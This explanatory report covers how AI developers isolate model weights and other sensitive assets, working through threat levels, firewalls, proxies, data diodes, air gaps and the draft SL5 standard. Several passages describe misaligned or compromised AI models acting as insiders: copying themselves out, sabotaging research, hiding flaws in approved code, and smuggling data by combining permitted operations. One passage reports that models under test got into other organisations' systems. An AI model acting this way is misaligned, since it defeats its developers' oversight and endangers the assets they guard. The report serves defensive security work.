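# Segregated environments for critical AI systems: isolating sensitive infrastructure from less sensitive computing

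## What is separated from what

In computer security, segregation means keeping a sensitive computing environment apart from less sensitive ones and restricting what may pass between them. Developers of large AI systems do this to protect their most valuable possession, the trained model, which is stored as numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The people who work with the weights also answer email, browse the web and install third-party software, often on computers that outsiders can reach, and segregation lets one organisation do both kinds of work.

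Without segmentation, an organisation has a flat network, in which every machine can contact every other. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government intelligence and cyber security agency, warns in *Implementing Network Segmentation and Segregation* (2021) that a single intrusion into such a network can give the intruder widespread access. Segmentation divides the network into parts so that its owner can control the traffic between them. Segregation adds rules for which machines may contact which others, and for what purpose, because dividing the network achieves little if all traffic can still pass between the parts.

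A zone is a group of systems with the same sensitivity and the same rules. In *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), a planning guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a zone does not necessarily inherit trust from its neighbour. One way to draw zones is by function. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divide an AI data centre into computing, storage, access and management zones. Model weights are present in at least two of these, since the storage zone holds them and the computing zone loads them, so dividing by function does not by itself determine who may access the weights.

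The line between two zones is a boundary, where a firewall or similar device allows, inspects or refuses traffic. Ingress is traffic entering a zone, and egress is traffic leaving it. In one arrangement that the Australian Signals Directorate describes, machines in a more trusted zone may open connections to a less trusted one, but not the reverse, except where users need to reach an application. This helps keep attackers out, but data can usually travel both ways once a connection is open, so the rule does little to stop an attacker who is already inside from stealing data.

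An allow list permits only the connections or programs listed on it. The alternative is to block known bad traffic and allow the rest. The Australian Signals Directorate prefers allow lists, partly because unusual activity is easier to detect when the permitted traffic is limited and known.

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a zone and outside networks, so data crosses only on physical media that somebody carries. TechTarget's *Air gapping* uses the term more loosely to include a "logical" air gap, in which encryption and access rules separate systems that share a network. Those systems are still connected, so by the stricter definition this is only segmentation. An air-gapped network can span several sites. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI developers against the most capable states, describes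 one that has encrypted links between its sites and no connection to anything outside.

### The assets and the computing around them

Thiergart and colleagues set three aims: confidentiality (protection against theft), integrity (protection against tampering) and availability (protection against loss). These aims mean quite different things for the main assets of an AI system.

| Asset | If someone steals it | If someone tampers with it | If the developer loses it |
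|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, including checkpoints (copies saved during training) | The thief can run or retrain the model without the developer's restrictions | The model misbehaves, perhaps only on inputs that the attacker chose | The developer falls back on an older copy or repeats the training |
| Training code and research results | A rival learns how to build a comparable model | Every later model may carry the fault | Staff reconstruct methods from memory and old copies |
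| Training data | Private or licensed material leaks | The model learns what the attacker planted ("poisoning") | Staff collect it again, if the sources still exist |
| Signing keys (proof of who approved a file) | The thief can pass off altered code or weights as genuine | Machines may accept the attacker's files and reject the developer's | Releases stop until staff install new keys everywhere |
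| Encryption keys | Stolen encrypted files become readable | Systems may lock data with a key the attacker holds | The developer's own encrypted weights become unreadable |
| Test environments and results | Test questions and findings about dangerous abilities leak | A model passes a test it should fail | Release decisions wait, or go ahead blind |
| Logs | Customers' questions leak, with clues to how the defences work | An intruder erases the traces | Nobody can reconstruct what happened |

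The weights come first because they are so expensive to produce. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* says they result from large investments in data, algorithms and computing, and calls them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports another point from RAND, that a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost. Training code is also valuable to a thief, who would need computing power and data to get anything from it but could keep using it for later models.

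A long training run saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state, at intervals so that a hardware failure does not waste weeks of work. Checkpoints are easy to forget, but the late ones are nearly finished models. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, an analysis by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, therefore recommends treating the places that store checkpoints as high-privilege systems.

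*Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partner agencies, includes logs and test results in its inventory of assets, even assessments of a model's potentially unsafe capabilities. Providers are to treat logs as sensitive data, but staff may store logs and test results like ordinary office paperwork. To guard against tampering, the NCSC advises developers to compute a cryptographic hash or signature of the model as soon as training ends. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file does. A signature also ties the file to the holder of a secret key. Anyone who steals that key can sign a doctored model, so the key needs as much care as the weights, even though it is only a few dozen bytes long.

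Even when a model's weights are isolated, attackers may be able to reconstruct its functionality by querying it through an ordinary application, as the NCSC notes. Thiergart and colleagues therefore count a model's outputs among the critical assets, because a rival can train an imitation on them. They also include its inputs, because these can contain poisoned data.

The less sensitive computing consists of office laptops, email, the public website, and ordinary research machines on which staff try out ideas with small models and public data. Intruders often get in here, typically by deceiving an employee with a targeted email. The Australian Signals Directorate advises keeping sensitive data separate from the environment in which staff use email and the web. It also describes an organisation that instead moved its web browsers and email programs into their own segment, which staff used through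 a remote desktop, because most of its network held sensitive data and separating all of it would have cost too much.

### Keeping intruders out, keeping data and code in

A boundary keeps intruders out mainly through ingress rules, which block people and machines that have no legitimate reason to enter the zone. It also needs egress rules to stop exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data, and to keep some running programs from acting outside their assigned place. A sandbox is a restricted environment for code that is not yet trusted. Guo and Tomlinson report that sandboxes are widely used to give AI agents (models that take actions through tools such as a browser or a command line) an isolated workspace to test and run code.

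An organisation can control network connections well in one direction and badly in the other. An office firewall typically refuses unsolicited connections from the internet but lets staff connect out to almost any website. That suits an office, but the same firewall would be nearly useless for protecting a store of model weights against a disgruntled employee, or against malicious software that arrived inside an update, because both start on the inside.

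Thiergart and colleagues place the systems that directly use the most sensitive weights in a small zone called the weight enclave. Only signed code that has passed testing may run there, which keeps hostile programs out. A physical limit on outbound bandwidth keeps the weights in, even if other defences fail. AI models run research experiments outside the enclave, in confined environments. Thiergart and colleagues also treat a model that sabotages research or copies itself out as a kind of insider threat. This first version of their draft has no measures aimed specifically at that threat, but they expect defences against states to address much of it.

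### Why the reach of one compromise matters

Lateral movement is an intruder's progress from one compromised system to others inside an organisation. The standard example is the 2013 breach of the US retailer Target, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) recounts in *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024). Criminals obtained logins belonging to a heating and air-conditioning contractor, which had access to Target's network so that it could monitor energy use and temperatures. They used those logins to install malicious software on the payment tills and stole the details of about 40 million cards. The contractor needed some access to the network, but none of its work involved payment cards. The NSA thinks segmentation and access control would probably have kept the contractor's logins away from the tills, though it made that judgement in hindsight,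 from press reports and a Senate committee's analysis.

Some compromise is close to certain in a large organisation. For illustration, if each of a company's 2,000 laptops independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance of at least one compromise would be about 86 per cent (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰). Halving the risk on every laptop would take a good deal of training and software, and would only lower that chance to about 63 per cent.

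In a flat network, the chance that an intruder gets within reach of the most sensitive server is also roughly 86 per cent. If two boundaries stand in between, and each stops nine intruders in ten, the chance that anyone gets through falls to about 2 per cent. This calculation overstates the protection, because it assumes that the boundaries fail independently, and one stolen administrator's password may open both. Even so, limiting what an intruder can reach reduces the risk much more than better protection for laptops would.

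CISA bases its advice on the same premise, that designers should assume breaches will occur and intruders are already in the network, and should minimise the damage. This reasoning also covers accidental faults, since CISA lists bugs and misconfigured systems, alongside malware and insiders, among the problems that smaller segments keep from spreading.

### An invented developer and its working day

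Norwick, an invented AI developer, has a single large model with a trillion parameters, each stored at one byte. (Eight-bit formats of that size are increasingly common, according to Guo and Tomlinson.) The weights therefore take up a trillion bytes, or one terabyte, and would fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail. An answer of 4,000 characters takes up about four kilobytes, so the weights are as large as 250 million such answers. Norwick has four zones:

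- The office network has the laptops, email and shared documents, with access to the web.
- The research cluster is where staff write training code, prepare training data and experiment with small models.
- The weight store holds the large model, its checkpoints and its keys, together with the machines that train and test it.
- Public serving answers customers over the internet.

To serve a model to the public, the zone most exposed to strangers has to work with a copy of the weights, the asset Norwick most wants to hide. Running a model means multiplying inputs by weights, and the AI developer Anthropic points out in a paper on confidential inference that this computation needs direct access to the values of both. The network that Thiergart and colleagues describe avoids this problem because it supports only development, training and internal use.

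Before writing any rules, Norwick has to understand its traffic. The NSA calls this data flow mapping, which means finding out where data is stored, what route it takes and how it changes along the way. A map of an ordinary Tuesday would look like this.

When a researcher signs in to the research cluster from her office laptop, her keystrokes go in and text for her screen comes back. The connection carries very little data, but anyone who steals her login can impersonate her.

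At ten a supplier delivers several hundred gigabytes of new training text. It enters the research cluster through a data transfer node, a gateway for moving bulk data between external and internal storage. Staff keep the text isolated until they have checked it, because its contents could be harmful.

By noon the researcher has finished a change to the training code. A colleague reviews and signs it, and the code moves into the weight store, followed by the checked data. The change is only a few kilobytes, the smallest delivery of the day, but it is perhaps the most dangerous because it will run where the weights are stored.

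The training run starts after lunch. All afternoon, Norwick's most sensitive zone sends progress figures and error messages out to the research cluster so that the researcher can see whether her change works. Meanwhile, testers send prompts into the weight store and read the answers, but the weights stay in the store.

At five, the managers approve a new version, and a signed copy of the full one-terabyte model moves from the weight store to public serving. This is the day's only transfer between environments that includes the weights.

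The public serving systems send logs of customers' prompts and the answers they received to the research cluster, where staff check them for faults and abuse. This means that text written by strangers also enters the research cluster.

Administrators need access to every zone to configure and repair the machines there. The Foundation for American Innovation puts the network they use in "Tier 0", among the systems that need the strictest protection.

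No work on Tuesday required an office laptop to contact the weight store, so an allow list can block that connection. An indirect route remains through the research cluster, which the laptop connects to and which supplies code to the weight store. Norwick needs both of those connections every working day.

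## Which threats the separation is meant to stop

Norwick's indirect route, from the laptops through the research cluster to the weight store, may be a trivial or serious weakness, depending on who tries to use it. An amateur working for a weekend would probably not get past the first login, but an intelligence service could assign a hundred people to it for a year.

The usual terms for such attackers come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts for it, including security staff at AI developers and national security officials. The report sorts attacks into five "operational capacities" (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind them, and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the capacity each should withstand. It counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its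 time had already leaked irreversibly.

### Five attackers and five levels

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs and untargeted attacks | One person with some expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers looking for an easy opportunity | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
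| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders are hard to place on this scale because a disgruntled researcher has little money but already has a login. RAND put them in OC3, reasoning that a solid defence against them costs about as much as one against a crime syndicate. SL2 therefore gives no assurance against employees, who are among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

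SL4 and SL5 differ largely in how highly the attacking state prioritizes the target. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, so a developer needs SL5 only if some state wants its model more than almost anything else. RAND says that an SL4 system can "likely" stop most OC4 operations, but only that an SL5 system could "plausibly" be claimed to stop most OC5 operations. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach.

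RAND also listed 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, and grouped them into nine categories. Four cover familiar digital intrusion: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking the access control system and going around it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical entry, compromised suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and spies who apply for jobs. Any of these can be a separate route to the weights, so spending on defences against one does not make up for a gap in another.

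The experts scored how feasible each of the 38 vectors was for each class of attacker. They judged eight to be infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, and a company that has only worried about criminals may have no defence against those eight. The scores are rough summaries of the experts' opinions. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones, so SL1 and SL2 are close to settled advice, while SL4 and SL5 are informed guesses. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

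RAND considered only theft of model weights, not attacks that corrupt or disable a model, so the levels on its scale do not measure how well a developer would withstand sabotage.

### What others have built on the levels

The draft *SL5 Standard* turns the top level into requirements. Lisa Thiergart and five colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, which began work in March 2025. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the group as a project of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology that brings together AI developers, data centre operators, chip providers and national security specialists. Thiergart and colleagues thank security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI for their contributions, but note that being listed does not mean endorsing the draft.

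Version 0.1, dated March 2026, is a preliminary draft with no legal force. It supplements an existing US government catalogue of security controls and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings, chips and staff vetting. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. It has since started building mock SL5 data centres with AI developers, according to a staff profile from the research programme MATS.

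The draft's reference attacker is RAND's OC5, which has the equivalent of about 1,000 experts, skills years ahead of public knowledge, and a budget of up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues assume the target is a developer close to fully automating AI research. That developer would earn more from using its model internally than from selling access to it, so it could more easily accept a network with no outside connections. Their threat model is wider than RAND's because it includes sabotage and misbehaving models.

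RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities for running trained models, with strict partitions and one-way data links. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a US national programme against theft, malicious modification and sabotage. Lower levels are also getting attention. NIST (2026) listed a talk on a "RAND SL3 Standard" next to one on the SL5 draft in the programme for a workshop on AI data centre security.

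### Ideas are harder to isolate than weights

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's framework from weights to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concluded that a developer generally cannot isolate these insights as a single digital artefact. A training method exists at once in code, documents, messages between colleagues and several people's memories, and a thief needs access to only one of these.

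Ideas can be harder to protect than model weights because they are small enough to remember and repeat. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights or pass it on in conversation. But participants in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

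In 2023 an intruder got into a forum where OpenAI staff discussed their work, but not into the systems that held the models, according to press reports of July 2024. Segregating the weights should achieve this, although the intruder may never have tried to go further. The boundary around the models did not protect the discussions, which took place outside it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 attack vectors for insights. Most come from the 2024 list, and six are new, including former employees, people who draw secrets out in conversation, and people who look over a researcher's shoulder. The main defence they recommend is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that no single person or system has all of it. At the second level, this is an informal habit of telling only the teams that need to know. At the fifth, nobody may work in two of the most sensitive compartments or work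 remotely on the protected insights, and some staff may have to live on site.

That would seriously hamper research, which often advances when somebody combines ideas from different projects. It may not always be worthwhile, because some methods lose their value within weeks as others discover them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a developer might reasonably choose a high level for its weights and a lower one for its ideas. Norwick's ideas are mostly in the office network and the research cluster, so a stronger boundary around the weight store does not protect them.

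### Seven threats, step by step

An outside intruder usually starts on a machine that matters little. RAND cites the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix became available. The intruder then tries to reach more sensitive machines, a stage called lateral movement. At Norwick, segregation blocks the direct step from a laptop to the weight store but leaves the research cluster open to anyone with the researcher's login. An intruder with that login can alter code bound for the store, and only her colleague's review could then stop it.

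A capable state may also attack the boundary itself. RAND counted 21 high-severity flaws over nine years in OpenSSL, which many servers use to encrypt their internet traffic. It expects capable attackers to know of several unreported flaws at any time, so its SL4 benchmark has four independent layers of security and its SL5 benchmark has eight.

Segregation reduces the threat from insiders, who do not need to break in, by limiting how many people have access. Most of Norwick's staff have no reason to enter the weight store, so the rules can keep them out. RAND's experts disagreed about how far to take this. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others found such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Those who need access for their work can still misuse it. Thiergart and colleagues want two people to approve any critical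 operation on the weights, with stricter background checks and monitoring for staff with more sensitive access. They are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough to keep out a state's agents without government help.

When a supplier is compromised, the customer carries the attack across the boundary. Somebody tampers with a software library or a chip before delivery, and Norwick installs it in the weight store because it comes from a trusted vendor. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated attacks through software suppliers as feasible even for amateurs, because AI development depends heavily on open-source code. Tampering with hardware is much harder for amateurs. If segregation leaves the store with no outbound connections, hostile code inside it cannot send anything to its author or fetch new instructions, but it can still do harm that needs no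 instructions, such as corrupting a training run. Suppliers who service equipment also need monitoring, and RAND's SL3 benchmark extends supply chain monitoring to the air conditioners, a sensible precaution after the Target breach.

Poisoned data can do harm without containing a working program. An attacker puts text on a website or into a licensed collection, the developer gathers it, and it takes effect when a model trains on it or reads it. Guo and Tomlinson note that AI data centres also fetch documents and database entries while a model is answering, so the model is still exposed after training. RAND left poisoning out in 2024 because it considered it an unlikely part of a theft, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a version in which the poisoned model gathers or leaks secrets.

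Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate staging area until it passes automated screening. This prevents the data from entering immediately and gives the developer time to inspect it. It does not identify which documents are poisoned, and they concede that reliable detection is an unsolved research problem. Their detailed rules require human review only for data that the screening has flagged or could not process, so people may never see a poisoned document that the screening misses.

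A saboteur can do damage by sending commands in, without taking any data out. Deleting Norwick's checkpoints takes a few keystrokes, and a limit on outbound traffic would not slow that down. Segregation does stop sabotage by people and programs that cannot reach the checkpoint store. It does not protect against misuse of the approved route, where a tired colleague might sign training code with a hidden flaw, or against attacks on services the store depends on, such as power and cooling.

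Protection against sabotage can conflict with protection against theft. Spare copies of the weights would let Norwick recover from a deletion, but RAND lists additional, less secure copies as one way weights get stolen. Isolation also slows repairs. Under RAND's SL5 benchmark, staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault.

Physical attacks bypass network rules. An intruder may steal a disk or leave a device behind, and RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a computer. Equipment also leaks information through side channels, such as radio emissions, power use or the time that a calculation takes. Even a machine with no network connection has these leaks, so only physical separation helps. Thiergart and colleagues specify shielded rooms, normally without windows, where no wireless device may enter and two authorised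 people must always be present. These measures guard against a lone visitor and a receiver in the car park, but not against an attacker who gets hold of the hardware, and makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from what their protections cover.

How much a side channel matters depends on the asset. At one kilobyte per second, Norwick's one-terabyte model would take about 32 years to leak, whereas a 32-byte encryption key would leak in a fraction of a second. Among the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted, some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that shielding to prevent such leaks was worth the money, but most from the intelligence world considered it essential against states. The Foundation for American Innovation finds that data centre standards rarely require enough shielding outside classified settings.

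The last threat is the model itself. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and a compromised one acts for an attacker who has poisoned or tricked it. Either could act as an insider, because developers that automate their research have models write code and run experiments. Segregation keeps such a model away from the weights and the internet, as long as the confinement works. In 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems.

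Even a perfectly confined model can do harm through the work it produces. Its code may contain a subtle flaw that staff miss when they approve the code and move it into more sensitive zones. A model may also combine permitted actions in a harmful way. Thiergart and colleagues warn that current AI chips cannot stop a program from combining individually authorised operations to smuggle data out. Some defences against human insiders, such as interviews with referees, have no obvious equivalent for a model, which is a problem for a standard whose main use case is a developer that leaves most of its research to AI.

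| Threat | Path it takes | Step that segregation blocks | Step that it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | Office machine, stolen login, research cluster, weight store | Direct connection from office to store | Connections that staff use every day |
| Insider | Valid login, then copying or tampering | Access for staff who do not need it | Misuse by those who do |
| Compromised supplier | Tampered product that the customer installs | Contact between hostile code and its author | Damage that needs no contact |
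| Poisoned data | Outside text that a model trains on or reads | Entry before screening | Poison that screening misses |
| Sabotage | Harmful commands or altered code | Commands from outside the zone | Approved changes, power and cooling |
| Physical and side-channel attack | Entry to the building, or signals that leave it | With physical separation, casual entry and distant receivers | Tampering with the hardware itself |
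| Misaligned or compromised model | Research tasks that staff assign to it | Direct access to weights and the internet | Flawed work that people approve |

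## Separating networks, from filtered zones to air gaps

A boundary between zones can be a few firewall rules or a physical gap with no cable across it. To see how these methods differ, suppose a software library in Norwick's weight store contains hostile code that tries to send a file to its author's server on the internet.

### Default refusal and allow lists

Under default refusal, a firewall drops every connection that no rule permits. The hostile code's request leaves its machine and passes through a switch to the firewall at the zone's boundary. The firewall compares the sender's address, the destination and the port (a number that identifies the type of service) with its rules. No rule permits a connection to the author's server, so the firewall drops the request and logs it.

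This refusal depends on the firewall's software, everyone who can edit its rules, and the absence of any other way out. Segments often share physical switches and are separated only by configuration, so one wrong setting can join two zones. Management networks are another common way around the firewall. Most servers contain a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, which lets administrators restart or reinstall the machine remotely. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends hardening access to these controllers and isolating the networks that administrators use. For sensitive environments, the Australian Signals Directorate suggests considering physically isolating those networks. It also calls for filtering on individual machines, because a firewall is not enough on its own.

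Norwick cannot block all outgoing traffic, because the researcher needs her progress figures. Its allow list therefore includes the machine in the research cluster that collects them. If the hostile code sends its file to that machine, a firewall that checks only addresses and ports will let it through. The code's author still has to get the file out of the research cluster. The allow list has cut the possible destinations from the whole internet to one machine, but the weight store now depends on that machine's security too.

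An intruder may also imitate a permitted machine by using its address. To prevent this, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends filtering by strong authentication, commonly with certificates, so that each machine proves its identity with a secret key. This does little against the hostile library, which runs on the permitted machine itself and may be able to use its key.

### Proxies and intermediate zones

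A proxy is a machine that accepts a connection from one side and opens a separate connection to the other. Organisations usually put it in an intermediate zone, often called a demilitarised zone, so that neither side contacts the other directly.

With a proxy in place, the hostile code has to send its file to the proxy, which reads the whole message. Norwick might permit only progress reports consisting of a time and six numbers. The proxy would check that the message has this form, copy the seven values into a new message and send that to the collector. The file does not have this form, so the proxy would block it. The code could still leak data slowly by hiding a little in the numbers of each report, which is one reason to limit the volume of outgoing traffic as well.

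The proxy's software has to read whatever an attacker sends it, and complicated software that reads hostile input tends to have flaws. An attacker who takes over the proxy controls a machine that both zones accept. The US catalogue of controls that Thiergart and colleagues build on therefore advises organisations to consider how trustworthy the filter is. It adds that the most advanced filters, made to move data between networks of different classification, are generally not available off the shelf.

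In the AI data centre that Guo and Tomlinson describe, the access zone faces outside networks, checks the identity of users and administrators, and provides web portals and data transfer. A developer who secures only this zone would miss the documents and database entries that storage systems fetch from outside while a model is answering.

### Hardware that passes data one way

A data diode is a device that passes data in one direction only. In a common design, one side has a light source, the other has a light sensor, and an optical fibre joins them. The sensor cannot emit light, so nothing travels back, whatever software is running on either side.

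If an inbound diode were the weight store's only link, the hostile code's request would stop at the sensor, which cannot transmit. No rule, password or update could change that. Norwick would still have to trust that the manufacturer built the device as described, that the technician installed it the right way round, and that nobody had added another cable.

Ordinary network connections do not work across a diode because they need messages in both directions, first to open the connection and then to confirm what has arrived. Software on each side has to replace this exchange, for instance by having the sender transmit everything several times. The sender still cannot learn through the diode whether a file arrived intact.

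A diode's direction determines which threat it stops. A diode that only lets data in keeps the weights from leaving but admits poisoned data and tampered code, while one that only lets data out blocks commands from outside but would let the weights leave. Norwick needs code and data to go in and progress figures to come out, so it would need two diodes, one in each direction. Together they form a two-way connection, and its safety depends largely on the software that checks what enters each diode.

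RAND's 2026 design for inference data centres addresses this by combining diodes with formally verified protocols for traffic between partitions. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design follows its specification. This is practical only for small designs, so RAND limits the system to minimal, purpose-built features. RAND says developers could build such centres today with proven technologies, but the centres would operate under severe limits, with little connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use.

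One-way links can also serve a single device. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) proposes a terminal that runs its model locally and receives data by broadcast or through a diode, with no return path. Session keys arrive through a separate optical channel. The paper gives a formal argument that this design reduces the threats to the terminal, but the argument holds only for the attackers the paper defines. Srinivasan and Vasu have a patent application pending on part of the design. The design would suit someone protecting confidential questions better than someone protecting valuable weights, because every terminal needs its own copy of the model.

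### The air gap

Srinivasan and Vasu call their terminal air-gapped, but a diode is still a network connection. If hostile code behind a true air gap tries to connect to the attacker's server, the operating system finds no route and the connection fails. There is no boundary device that could let the traffic through by mistake.

An air gap instead depends on people to keep the network disconnected. Staff must not connect phones, wireless cards or technicians' laptops, and someone has to control every disk that goes in or out. Nevo lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the ways attackers could get at model weights. Thiergart and colleagues ban wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing from the protected rooms.

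An air gap is incompatible with how most developers earn money. According to RAND's 2024 report, customers commonly need models to be available online, which severely limits how far a developer can isolate them. Norwick could air-gap its weight store, but not its public serving systems, which hold a copy of the same weights.

Some customers want their AI systems isolated. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) argues for air-gapped systems because of concerns about data sovereignty, security and privacy when organisations use models in the cloud. An air-gapped system keeps queries on the customer's premises, but the developer has to deliver the model weights there and rely on the customer to guard them.

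### The SL5 network

Thiergart and colleagues combine an air gap around the whole network with stricter filtering inside it. The filtering is strictest around "covered models", the models a developer has decided need the highest protection.

| Place | Work done there | Rule for running code | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight enclave | Training, fine-tuning, inference (running the model) and interpretability research on covered models | Only tested and signed code; no interactive programming | A controlled boundary with the rest of the SL5 network; no direct link to another enclave |
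| Rest of the SL5 network | Prototyping, lower-risk models, and experiments that AI models design and run | Code without full human review may run in confined machines with limited privileges | Encrypted links between sites; nothing outside |
| Black zone | Work that needs no access to protected information | Outside the rules for the SL5 network | No network path to protected information |

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal calculations, so it needs direct access to the weights. An experiment on a small new model does not need access to a covered model's weights, even if the covered model proposed it. The covered model writes the experiment's code inside the enclave, and the code then runs outside. This keeps unreviewed code away from the weights without making the automated researcher wait for human approval of every attempt. However, the network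 around the enclaves then runs a lot of code that nobody has fully reviewed, so it is very important to confine the machines on that network.

The draft calls the enclaves "air-gapped subnetworks", which is confusing because code and requests cross their boundary over a network. The enclaves are air-gapped from the outside world but only segmented from the rest of the SL5 network. Thiergart and colleagues still want physical isolation as well as access controls, with a hardware limit on outgoing traffic. Whether each enclave needs its own rack, room or building remains undecided.

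Suppose a researcher in a San Francisco office wants to question a covered model in a distant data centre. She first enters a red zone, a hardened area that contains every machine with a network path to protected information. She goes in through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops anyone from following her. She types her question at a wired terminal. Two encryptors encrypt it before it crosses the link between the sites, and matching devices decrypt it at the other end. The enclave's boundary accepts the question as a permitted type of request, the model computes an answer inside the enclave, and only the answer comes back.

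The two encryptors are connected in series and must come from different suppliers. If both came from the same supplier, a single mistake in its firmware or key handling might expose the traffic. With two suppliers, an attacker on the line would need a flaw in each device. Thiergart and colleagues take this requirement from the NSA's "Rule of Two" and set a minimum US certification level for the devices, adding that government-grade encryptors may be preferable if the government is willing to help. Using two devices makes the connection less reliable. If each blocks all traffic when it breaks, as a secure device should, a fault in either cuts the site off. The draft does not specify how to build in spares.

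Red zones have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, with soundproofing against eavesdroppers. A black zone may be in the same building, which lets visitors and office staff work nearby, but it may not have a cabled path to protected information. All enclave traffic leaving a red zone must travel through hardened conduit with alarms, even if it is encrypted. The usual US rules for classified facilities require this only for unencrypted traffic. The rule seems hard to apply to an office in another city, and the draft's overview mentions such conduit only for nearby connections.

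### Training across several sites

Each weight enclave must fit inside one physical facility. A developer may have several enclaves, but any transfer between them that exceeds the limit on outgoing traffic must go on encrypted disks carried under guard. This causes little trouble when the developer moves a finished model once a month, but it is a serious obstacle to training one model at several sites.

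During training, the chips calculate gradients, the adjustments to make to the weights after each batch of data. Chips working on the same model have to combine their gradients, or their copies of the model will diverge. At one byte per parameter, a full set of gradients for Norwick's model takes up a terabyte. If two sites exchanged a set every 20 seconds, each would have to send 50 gigabytes per second. Any limit meant to keep a one-terabyte model from leaking would have to be far lower.

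A courier could easily carry the terabyte, but perhaps only once a day, so there would be one exchange instead of 4,320. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges on physical media as a speculative option for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Each site can spend long periods generating attempts, so this kind of training may tolerate old weights better than other methods. Thiergart and colleagues concede that distributed training may be infeasible under the rule, or may need methods very different from today's.

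The draft lists this among its three main open questions. It is unclear whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against the most capable states, even with several encryptors in a row. The draft already relies on encryptors for ordinary traffic between sites, but a compromised link between enclaves would be much worse, because it would have to be fast enough to carry the entire model. If analysis showed that such links were safe, the requirement could change. Otherwise, a developer would have to put all the chips for its largest training run in one place or accept slower training.

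### The record of crossed air gaps

States have been getting malware across air gaps for well over a decade. An early case was Stuxnet, malware meant for sabotage. It came to light in 2010, when Siemens-made equipment at an Iranian nuclear site began to malfunction for no apparent reason. According to the Center for Internet Security's article *SATAn Targets Air-Gapped Computers with Data Theft, Spying*, a team from Belarus found evidence that somebody had physically planted the malware on the equipment.

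The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 publicly known malware frameworks built to reach air-gapped networks, four of which had emerged in the first half of 2020. All of them used USB drives to carry data across the gap, attacked Windows, and carried out some form of espionage. ESET attributes all of them to advanced, persistent groups, and SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reports that some have been attributed to states with high confidence.

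With most of the frameworks, the attackers first compromised a machine with internet access by familiar means such as an email attachment. When somebody plugged a USB drive into that machine, the malware copied itself onto the drive. An employee then carried the drive to the isolated network, where the malware collected files and stored them on the drive to be carried back out. The boundary failed because staff had to move files across it and the isolated computers accepted the drives they brought. In rarer cases, no connected machine was involved, and the attackers apparently had a person on site.

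The attacks continued after the review. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports ESET's later finding that a group called GoldenJackal stole sensitive information from European governments' air-gapped systems at least three times, again using USB drives. Nobody has established who is behind the group, but a state is the main suspect.

Researchers, notably Mordechai Guri's team at Ben-Gurion University, have demonstrated many more exotic ways to get data off an isolated computer. ESET found no publicly documented attack that used one, so it advises defenders to deal with USB drives before worrying about these channels. That seems right for most organisations, but it is weaker advice for a developer facing the most capable states, whose best operations are the least likely to become public.

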